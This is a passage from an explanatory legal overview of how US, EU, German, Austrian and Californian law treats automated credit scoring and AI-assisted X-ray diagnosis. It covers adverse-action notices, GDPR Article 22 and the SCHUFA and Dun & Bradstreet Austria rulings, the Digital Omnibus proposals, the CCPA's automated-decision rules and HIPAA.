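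Because the data are mostly at fault, a lender needs more information to fix the problem, such as records of rent payments or of money moving through a bank account. Using this information means collecting more personal data from the people with the shortest records. Building a separate model for each group would be illegal in many cases, and it could fix much of the problem only if the models were at fault.

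The number of people affected is also hard to estimate. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 26 million American adults had no credit file at one of the national bureaus and another 19 million had too little recent history for a score. Ten years later it corrected the 26 million figure to about half that, and estimated that about 7 million had no file in 2020. The thin-file problem did not shrink as much, because people who gain a file may still have very little in it.

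### What must an American lender tell someone it refuses?

ECOA requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender denies the application, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the FCRA also requires it to name the bureau, disclose the score it used, and explain the applicant's rights to get a free report and dispute errors. Many people first learn of a mistake in their file from this notice.

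The official commentary on Regulation B suggests ways to find the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Late payments | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 29 | None |

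The lender would give existing debts and late payments as the main reasons. This works well when a model adds up points. In a more complex model, high debt might matter only for people with irregular incomes, so part of the refusal is due to the combination of the two. Methods of explaining the decision divide this combined effect in different ways, so they can rank the reasons differently.

Even when a lender gives its true reason for refusing credit, the refusal may still be wrong. Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to check whether equally accurate models give different results for the same person, but ECOA does not require this.

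In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender can't use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't identify the reasons for a refusal. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender can't pick the nearest reason from the CFPB's sample form if the real one is different or more specific. For example, a lender that refused someone because of where they shopped would have to say more than "purchasing history".

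The CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars lists the 2023 one. The withdrawal may not be final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

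The statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, with no exception for complicated models, so lenders would be unwise to treat the withdrawal of the documents as permission to give vague ones. A lender is now less likely to face a federal investigation based on those documents, but refused applicants can sue, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, explains how their lawyers can still use the documents in court.

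The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three areas of change, and the duty to give reasons is not among them. The most important change for credit scoring concerns disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

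Previously, applicants could bring disparate-impact claims to challenge a model that wrongly refused many more people from one ethnic group because their files were thin, even if the lender meant no harm. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not allow such claims. Inaccurate scores for one group usually arise unintentionally from the data, so a rule that covers only intentional discrimination will miss most of them. Supporters of the change can point out that the Act never mentions disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's view, and some state laws still allow disparate-impact claims.

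### What does the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive add?

The EU regulates the lender's assessment more directly. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has required member states to apply new rules since 20 November 2026. The rules cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans, but not mortgages. The directive takes effect through national laws, which may differ in detail.

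A lender must assess whether the borrower can repay, using "relevant and accurate" information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan, so a lender should need less of it for a €300 phone than for a €30,000 car. Lenders may ask for proof of income, existing debts and assets, and may consult a credit database. They must verify the information where appropriate. They may not use data from social networks or the GDPR's sensitive categories of data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin.

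These restrictions protect privacy but may make some scores less accurate. Health problems can lead to missed payments, so a model with medical records might predict default better, but the EU has decided that a better prediction does not justify using those records.

If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
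- a chance to give their own view
- a review of the assessment and the decision.

The lender must tell refused applicants that it used automated processing and that they have this right. If it refused the loan because of a database check, it must also identify the database and the kinds of data it considered. The right applies even if an employee made the final decision. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which the EU's Court of Justice has applied to credit scores, are narrower in this respect.

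The European explanation should be fuller than the American one, which can be a list of two or three factors. But the applicant has to ask for it, and the directive does not specify how much of a model's logic the lender must reveal. The directive also sets no level of accuracy for the model, and the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

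Mistakes could have a stronger effect in Europe, because a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. If a coding error like Equifax's lowered a good applicant's score enough, the lender might feel legally bound to refuse. Running the same score again would repeat the error, so to catch it a reviewer would have to look at the applicant's income, debts and payment record and ask why the score was so low.

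## What does the GDPR require when a machine judges a person?

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, limits the data an organisation may use to judge people, requires those data to be correct and secure, and restricts decisions that a machine takes alone. It sets no minimum accuracy for a model. A company that breaks the regulation's basic principles or violates people's rights can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

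### What data may the system use?

An organisation needs a legal ground under Article 6 for everything it does with personal data. Consent is the best known, but there are five others. The online lender can argue that it needs an applicant's data to prepare the contract they asked for, and that consumer-credit law obliges it to check whether they can repay. A public hospital can argue that it needs patients' data to carry out its public task. A credit bureau has no contract with most of the people in its files, so it usually relies on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those people's interests.

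Article 9 is stricter and bars organisations from using sensitive data, such as health records, unless an exception applies. The hospital can rely on the exception for diagnosis and care, provided the people handling the data have a duty of secrecy. The vendor will probably need a different exception to train its next product on the patient's X-ray.

The lender may receive health data without asking for them, for example in a bank statement that shows payments to a cancer clinic. The EU's Court of Justice has held that Article 9 can cover data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The lender would be wise to remove such payments before they reach the model.

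### Is a wrong prediction inaccurate data?

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and Article 16 lets people have wrong data corrected. These rules are easy to apply to a debt that a bureau wrongly lists as unpaid, but harder to apply to a score. For example, a lender's model might give someone a 14% risk of default, and the lender might refuse the loan even though the person would have repaid it.

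One answer is that the score was accurate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) explains that SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, bases its scores on how people with comparable characteristics have behaved. If 14 of every 100 people in such a group default, a 14% risk accurately describes the group, including the 86 who repay. *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam, supports this view. The court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate can't use the right to correction to replace wrong answers, because they accurately record what the candidate knew. Similarly, a score may accurately record what the model estimated.

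The opposite answer also starts from the purpose of the data. A lender uses scores to judge who will repay, not to record what its model once estimated, so a score that predicts badly is unfit for that purpose. Because a score is personal data, the accuracy principle applies to it as much as to a date of birth.

The first answer is more convincing for a single unlucky prediction, because otherwise almost every probability would become inaccurate as soon as the person repaid or defaulted. But that answer does not excuse a badly calibrated model. If only 5% of people given a 14% risk of default actually default, the figure is false even as a statement about the group, and a borrower could prove this without showing what they would have done.

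The dispute matters less for automated decisions. Under Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise "the risk of errors". A preamble is not binding by itself, but the Court of Justice has held that any national law authorising automated decisions must require both. A lender relying on such a law would have to reduce its model's errors whether or not they count as inaccurate data.

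### What must the designer build in?

Data minimisation means using only data that are relevant and necessary for the purpose. The lender could test whether each input is necessary by removing one at a time and measuring the model's performance again. If including the applicant's email provider raises the AUC only from 0.900 to 0.901, the lender will struggle to show that it is necessary.

German law is more specific about credit scores. The inputs must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and a score may not be based on addresses alone. A bureau's score may take an unpaid debt into account only if there is good evidence for it, such as a final court judgment, or if the creditor has warned the debtor and the debtor does not dispute the debt. To give this warning, the creditor must send two written reminders, the first at least four weeks before the bureau counts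 the debt, and tell the debtor that a credit bureau might count it.

Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into a system from the start. The English hospital trusts did this when they replaced patients' identities with codes before sending X-rays to the cloud. The article also covers default settings. If a vendor's software keeps every image for ever by default, the hospital should change that setting before using the software with patients.

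Under Article 35, an organisation must assess the likely effects on people before it starts any high-risk use of their data. High-risk uses include extensive automated evaluation that leads to important decisions, and large-scale use of health data, so both the lender and the hospital will normally need an assessment. They must describe the system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. Because the assessment concerns effects on people, the risks should include a missed cancer or a wrongly refused loan as well as a data leak. If a high risk remains, they must consult the data-protection authority before going ahead.

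Article 32 requires security suited to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. It mentions encryption, regular testing, the ability to restore data after an incident, and the "resilience" of systems. This security duty is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring robustness, but a hospital could meet it fully while its X-ray tool performed badly on images from a new machine. Separate rules cover contracts with processors, transfers abroad and notices after a breach.

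### When may a machine decide alone?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so nobody has to object before it applies. There are three exceptions:

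- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In all three cases, the organisation must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

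The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data. A machine may decide alone on the basis of health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals normally rely on the exception for diagnosis and care, which allows them to use software to help diagnose patients but not to let the software diagnose them by itself.

### The SCHUFA case

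A bank refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

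OQ complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she took it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

SCHUFA's position would have left borrowers with nobody to ask. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. On 7 December 2023 the judges ruled against SCHUFA, finding that the score met all three conditions of Article 22:

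- **There was a decision.** The term is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **It was solely automated.** SCHUFA's system had calculated the score from personal data without human involvement.
- **It had a significant effect.** According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

The employee at the bank made no difference, because the machine had in effect decided before the file reached them.

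A score is a decision in this sense only if the lender draws strongly on it, and the judges gave no percentage for what counts as "strongly". Suppose Bank A and Bank B each receive 100 applications from people with low scores. Bank A refuses 97. Bank B looks at the applicants' income and savings, and refuses 55. The score very probably determines the outcome at Bank A but probably not at Bank B, even if SCHUFA calculated it the same way for both. A bureau therefore can't know whether Article 22 applies to it without knowing how its customers use its scores.

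Even Bank A's 97 refusals don't prove that the score determines the outcome, since its staff might have found independent reasons to refuse in most of the files. The best evidence would come from applicants with a low score but otherwise strong finances. If Bank A refuses them too, the score determines the outcome.

The online lender runs its own model. If it refuses applicants without an employee looking at the file, the automated decision is plainly its own, and none of this reasoning is needed to show that.

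The ruling did not ban credit scoring, because the three exceptions remain. Germany's scoring law might provide one of them, but the Wiesbaden court doubted this because the law regulates the use of scores, not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

### What must an explanation contain?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the bureau told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

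In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the bureau had not explained itself properly. The bureau added nothing to its explanation, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court said she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The expert also wanted the bureau to list scores it had produced by the same method during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

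Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a person judged by an automated system has a right to an explanation that lets them understand which of their data the system used and how it arrived at the result. This right applies even when the model is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people could not understand either.

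The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Take the earlier example of a lender that approves applicants when 3*i* − 4*d* + 1 is above zero, with income (*i*) and debt (*d*) measured in standard deviations. Someone with average income and debts half a standard deviation above average scores:

3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 + 1 = −1

The applicant would pass if *d* fell by more than 0.25 or *i* rose by more than 0.33. If one standard deviation is €8,000 for debt and €12,000 for yearly income, the lender could write, "We would have approved your application if your debts had been just over €2,000 lower, or your income just over €4,000 a year higher."

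Anyone can understand this, and the applicant can see from it which records to check. But it does not show that debt should count so heavily. A competitor could also work out from it that €1 of debt counts as much as €2 of yearly income. In a model this simple, a few such letters would be enough to work out the rest of the formula.

Trade secrets can therefore be a concern, but the company does not decide what stays secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores that the Vienna expert wanted. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court of Justice held that this rule breached the GDPR, because a country can't fix the result of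 that weighing in advance.

CK could also demand the credit profile that the bureau had sent to the phone company, and an explanation of why it differed from what the bureau had told her. The two results contradicted each other, so at least one did not accurately record the assessment behind the refusal. That is a data accuracy problem regardless of how one understands predictions.

### What happened after the rulings?

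OQ's case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA owed her a fuller explanation of her score of 85.96%. A SCHUFA score of this kind estimates the chance that a person will meet their obligations, so if the score was well calibrated, about 14% of people with her score would default. An Austrian order against another credit bureau, KSV1870, also followed the SCHUFA ruling.

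In September 2025 Hamburg's data-protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company for not adequately explaining its automated refusals of credit-card applications. The applicants had good credit ratings and had asked why they were refused. The authority did not have to prove that the model was inaccurate, which would have been much harder.

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria. People can see how many points they receive for each criterion. This comes close to the kind of explanation the judges described in CK's case, though a score that adds up points may predict less well than a more complex model.

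The courts have been more favourable to credit bureaus on how long they may keep data. On the day of the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice also held that a bureau may not keep a record of a person's discharge from insolvency longer than the public register does, which in Germany is six months. A court in Cologne later applied similar reasoning to records of ordinary debts and held that SCHUFA had to delete them once the debts were paid. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision on 18 December 2025, accepting that fixed periods can be lawful if the bureau also considers special circumstances. Under the industry's code of conduct, a bureau normally keeps a settled debt on file for three years, or 18 months if the debtor paid quickly and has no other bad entries.

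The accuracy principle doesn't require a true record of a late payment to be deleted. How long the record can be kept depends on how long it remains necessary. Old defaults may help predict new ones, but each extra year on file makes borrowing harder for someone whose finances have recovered.

### Does the doctor decide?

If the hospital's radiologist nearly always agrees with the X-ray tool, one can readily argue from the SCHUFA case that the tool has made the decision, because the banks' employees were also formally free to ignore the score.

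Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, which the judges cited in CK's case, human involvement must be more than token. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A radiologist clearly has that authority and competence and can also examine the X-ray, whereas the bank's staff could not see how SCHUFA had reached its score.

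A high rate of agreement proves little by itself. Suppose the tool is right about 90% of images and a radiologist working alone is right about 95%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 86% of images even if the radiologist never sees the tool's output:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The images that the tool gets wrong are more revealing. There would be 100 of them in 1,000 images, and a radiologist working alone would judge about 95 of those 100 correctly. If the radiologist gets only 40 right after seeing the tool's answer, the tool is in practice deciding many of these cases. A hospital could check this by having radiologists read a random sample before they see the output. It could also record how often they overrule the tool and how long they spend on each image.

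So a doctor who nearly always accepts the output may still be making the decision, but not if they no longer really examine the images. In that case, the hospital would probably be breaking Article 22, because it is using health data without either justification the article allows. The hospital would be mainly responsible because the X-ray tool's vendor is only a processor, whereas SCHUFA was a controller in its own right.

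How the tool's output is used also matters. Moving an image up the reading queue is fully automated, but in the English trial it hardly changed the time to diagnosis, so it would be difficult to call the effect on the average patient significant. If a hospital let the tool clear "normal" X-rays without a radiologist reading them, the effect on a patient whose cancer was missed would be severe.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

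In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes it as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

The Commission wanted Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted the article to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

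The new opening would probably have changed little, because the exceptions would have stayed much the same. The clarification about contracts matters far more. A bank employee could in principle assess every loan application, so on a strict reading an automated refusal is never necessary for the contract. The online lender would then need explicit consent or a law that authorises the decision. Under the Commission's text, the lender could refuse applicants automatically, as long as it reviewed the decision when they asked.

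Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, did not like the rewrite. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the change to Article 22 from the first Council text. In June, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR changes in the fourth draft by the Council's presidency, the country chairing the talks. None concerned Article 22. The presidency argued that simplification should not alter the GDPR's core principles, and noted that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine.

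The idea may have survived in a weaker form, in the preamble, which can guide a court but can't override the article itself. In discussing the contract exception, the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, still said that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take, and should choose the less intrusive of equally effective systems.

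The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The main GDPR changes that White describes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* concern pseudonymised data and the use of sensitive data for biometric checks and AI training, and do not include a new Article 22.

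The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv calls the Council's approach to the GDPR as a whole a step in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so gives regulators more power over what the law means. This objection applies well to Article 22, because if the clarification appears only in the recitals, a lender still won't know whether its regulator will accept that an automated refusal is necessary.

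Digital-rights groups think the existing article is worth defending. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls it one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Loans, phones, electricity and insurance all involve contracts, so a broad contract exception would cover many of the automated decisions that matter most to people. A right to a review afterwards helps only those who ask for one and can wait. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month. She won her first court ruling in 2019 but was still trying to get an explanation in 2025.

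The strongest business argument is that banning automated refusals would not guarantee better decisions. An employee who confirms every low score adds cost and delay without protecting anybody. A sensible compromise would let lenders automate decisions but require them to give every refused applicant a short explanation, like the one about debts and income, even if the applicant doesn't ask for one. Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions on almost any legal ground, if people can get information, contest the decision and have a human review it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data.

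The European Parliament could still restore the Commission's version. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Parliament can start negotiating with the Council only after it agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

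## What does California's privacy law require, and whom does it leave out?

California's main privacy law, the CCPA, gives people some of the same rights as the GDPR, and from 1 January 2027 its regulations will restrict automated decisions about loans and health care. But the law exempts most patient records and most data about personal loans, because other laws already protect them. It therefore hardly affects the hospital's X-ray tool or the online lender's scoring model, and it sets no minimum accuracy for either.

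### What must a business do with personal data?

California's privacy law applies only to a "business." According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a company qualifies if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, has data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

Californians can ask a business what personal data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected and have data deleted. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if necessary. Personal data include inferences, so someone can ask to see a score as well as the facts behind it.

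The right to correction protects the accuracy of data. If the wrong information came from another company, a business must now name that company or tell it about the mistake, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Things to Know Before 2026 Updates*. This should make a corrected error less likely to reappear when that company next sends data.

It is less clear whether a person can have a score corrected. Zweifel-Keegan explains that Colorado's new law on automated decisions lets people correct the facts behind a decision but not opinions, predictions or scores. California's rules on automated decisions do not mention correction, so a borrower would have to rely on the general right to correction and argue, as a European might, that a badly calibrated score is inaccurate.

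A business may use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate, and that either match what people would expect or fit the context in which it collected the data. The regulations give the example of a cloud storage company that uses customers' files to develop facial recognition, which has only a weak link to what the customers wanted. A budgeting app that sold its users' spending records to train a lender's model would face the same objection.

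Finally, a business must keep personal data reasonably secure. If it doesn't, and someone steals certain unencrypted data, such as Social Security numbers or medical information, each person affected can claim between $107 and $799 without proving a loss. A theft of 100,000 people's records could cost the business between $10.7 million and $79.9 million. People can't sue under the CCPA for other violations and have to complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general instead.

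### When has a machine made the decision?

The new rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology", or ADMT. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define this as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must:

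- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A radiologist who examines each X-ray and writes the report passes this test, but a loan officer who sees only a score and clicks "confirm" does not.

Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the test as close to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions, but the two can give different results. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice asked how strongly the bank relied on the score, while California's test depends on what the reviewer does. Suppose a loan officer carefully reads 100 files with low scores and refuses 97. The 97 refusals would be evidence in Europe that the score had determined the outcome,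 but in California the lender would not be using ADMT.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's original proposal, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, such as a score that a loan officer treated as a key factor. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft exceeded the agency's powers and conflicted with existing exemptions. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency not to overregulate AI, StateScoop reports. The final version is narrower and no longer mentions artificial intelligence, though the agency says it still applies to AI that meets the definition.

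The rules apply only to "significant decisions", meaning decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care. Lending includes instalment plans, and health care includes diagnosis and treatment. The rules do not cover advertising, and they probably do not cover a model that only sets the interest rate after someone else has approved the loan. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law can cover prices and other terms if they are bad enough to keep someone from getting the service.

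### What can the person do about it?

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must notify people before it collects data for that purpose. The notice must explain the specific purpose, which kinds of data affect the output, how the business uses the output, and how it would make the decision if the person opted out.

People can then opt out, and the business must decide some other way. If someone opts out after the processing has begun, the business has 15 business days to stop and must pass the request on to its service providers. It must wait at least 12 months before asking the person to change their mind.

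A lender does not have to offer this choice if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the output and consider whatever the applicant sends in. An applicant with a letter proving that a debt was settled would therefore be entitled to have a person read it, which rarely happened in the disputes Equifax handled.

Most lenders will probably prefer appeals because they are cheaper than reviewing every file. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a week and refuses 400. If an employee spent six minutes on each application, the reviews would take 100 hours. If one in ten refused applicants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the appeals would take 20 hours. But suppose 40 of the 400 refusals were mistakes. If those applicants were no more likely than the others to appeal, an employee would look at only four of them. The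 number might be higher, because people who know of an error in their file are more likely to complain, but an applicant can't easily spot a mistake in the model itself.

An applicant can also ask how the system reached its result. The business must explain the purpose, logic and outcome in plain language, so that the applicant understands how it used their data. It may leave out trade secrets. Unlike in the EU, the business first decides what stays secret, so the applicant may never learn what it left out.

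### Do the rules require accuracy?

California's privacy regulations do not require systems used for loans or health care to be accurate. The nearest thing to an accuracy requirement is that a system "works for the business's purpose", and it applies only to certain decisions about work and education. An employer that uses software solely to judge whether candidates can do a job need not offer an opt-out if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations give no metric or threshold for deciding whether software works. An employer whose software fails this condition can still use it if it offers an opt-out or an appeal.

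The required risk assessment may indirectly lead a business to measure accuracy. The business must complete it before using ADMT for significant decisions, training a model for them, or processing sensitive data such as health information. It must describe the system's logic, including any assumptions and limitations, and weigh the benefits against the risks to consumers' privacy. The regulations use "privacy" broadly, and their examples of harm include discrimination and lost economic opportunities. A lender would almost certainly have to measure its model's errors to judge how many people the model would wrongly refuse. But checking that the system works is only one of the possible safeguards the regulations list, so a lender could choose others, such as encryption.

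A business must review the assessment at least every three years, and within 45 days of any material change that makes harm more likely or more serious. Drift might count as such a change. If a recession made a model wrongly refuse many more people, the lender would struggle to argue that the risk had not changed, although it might not notice the mistakes.

For uses that began before 2026, businesses have until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment. By 1 April 2028 they must send the agency a summary, which contains little more than the number of assessments, the kinds of data involved and a signed statement. The agency can demand the full reports, which businesses must then supply within 30 days.

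The regulations cover security in much more detail. A business needs a yearly cybersecurity audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. It also needs one if its revenue is above the CCPA threshold and it handles either data on at least 250,000 people or households or sensitive data on at least 50,000 people. The first audit reports are due on 1 April 2028 for companies with revenue above $100 million, and in 2029 or 2030 for smaller companies.

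The audit covers 18 areas, including encryption, access controls, backups, software updates and the supervision of service providers. It must include any cloud systems the company rents. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent, and can't rely mainly on what managers say. None of the 18 areas covers the model's robustness, so a lender could pass every part of the audit with a model that changes its decision whenever an applicant moves €50 between accounts.

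### Which data are exempt?

The CCPA has four main exemptions for health and financial data:

- The health exemptions cover patient data under the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and medical information under California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA). TrueVault's *What Types of Collection Are Excluded Under the CCPA?* adds that providers are exempt to the extent that they treat other patient information in the same way.
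- The financial exemptions cover data subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), the federal law on financial privacy, and data that credit bureaus, lenders and others handle as the FCRA allows. As Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 15. Exemptions* and Zwicky (2026), in *California Delete Act Exemptions*, show, neither financial exemption removes the right to sue after a data breach.

These exemptions mostly follow the data, not the company, so one company may have to sort its records into several groups.

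| Case | Mainly exempt | Still covered by the CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patients' records and X-rays | Data on website visitors, job applicants and staff, if the hospital is a business |
| Wellness app | Medical records it stores for users; data from mental or reproductive health services | Steps, sleep, location and advertising data, if the company is a business |
| Bank | Data on personal accounts and loans, except in breach lawsuits | Data on job applicants, website visitors and people seeking business loans |
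| Online lender | Personal loan applications and credit files, except in breach lawsuits | Marketing and browsing data on people who have not applied |

California's privacy law normally doesn't cover public or non-profit hospitals. A for-profit hospital is exempt when it handles the X-ray, and so is a vendor that analyses it on the hospital's behalf. It is unclear how far the exemption extends beyond patient information. Carlton Fields' *Applying the CCPA to Health Care* suggests that hospitals should assume it covers only patient information, though the wording might support a broader reading. The rules count health care decisions as significant, but they will apply to few decisions about patients because almost all the data are exempt.

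HIPAA covers only health providers, insurers, data clearing houses and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover an app that records sleep and exercise. The CCPA then applies if the company is large enough. An app with 60,000 Californian users and $5 million in revenue from subscriptions would probably be too small. If a user imports hospital records into an app that the CCPA covers, the CMIA may protect those records while the CCPA protects the user's step count.

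Regulators have used both laws against companies of this kind. In 2020 Glow, which makes a fertility app, paid $250,000 to settle the attorney general's claims under the CMIA and other laws. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million under the CCPA. The attorney general said Healthline kept sharing data with advertisers after people opted out, including article titles that suggested a reader had a particular illness. Neither case was about the accuracy of a prediction.

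The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) protects people who want a financial product for personal, family or household purposes, so it probably doesn't cover a self-employed plumber who applies for a bank loan to buy a work van. If the bank's software refused the plumber without human involvement, California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) would apply, except to any exempt credit-bureau data. They would not apply if the plumber wanted the van for family holidays. The rules also cover the bank's recruitment software, so the bank may have to show that this software works if it does not want to offer candidates an opt-out or an appeal. It has no such duty for the software that scores mortgage applicants.

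GLBA also applies to non-bank lenders, so an online lender's applications, credit files and resulting scores are mostly exempt from California's privacy law. The law still covers data on people who visit the lender's website or appear on a marketing list but never apply. In the closest example in the regulations, an insurer tracks website visitors to show them advertisements on other sites. The insurer must let those visitors opt out of the sharing of their data because they have not applied for a financial product.

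Federal privacy rules treat information from cookies, small files that identify a browser, as financial information once it relates to someone who has sought a loan. If a visitor to a lender's website later applies for a loan, the lender could argue that the earlier browsing history is also exempt from California's law.

### What protects the exempt data?

HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets hospitals use patient data for treatment, payment and running the hospital, and for other listed purposes such as public health. Most other uses need the patient's written permission. A hospital must use or disclose only the minimum data necessary, except for treatment and a few other purposes. Patients can see their records and ask for corrections, but the hospital may refuse a correction if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then add a statement of disagreement.

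The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finished revising the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing the changes, according to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026). Hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to give patients their records. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the compliance deadline as 19 July 2027. Transfers to personal health apps will be free, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). HIPAA usually doesn't protect the app's copy, so easier access will also put more health data outside HIPAA's protection.

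HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and their contractors to assess the risks to electronic patient data, control access, keep logs, and guard against improper changes or destruction. Guarding against improper changes helps prevent someone from altering an X-ray before an AI tool reads it, but the rule does not require the tool to handle an altered image. Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means a hospital must adopt them if they are reasonable in its circumstances. If they are not, it must document why and use an equivalent measure where reasonable.

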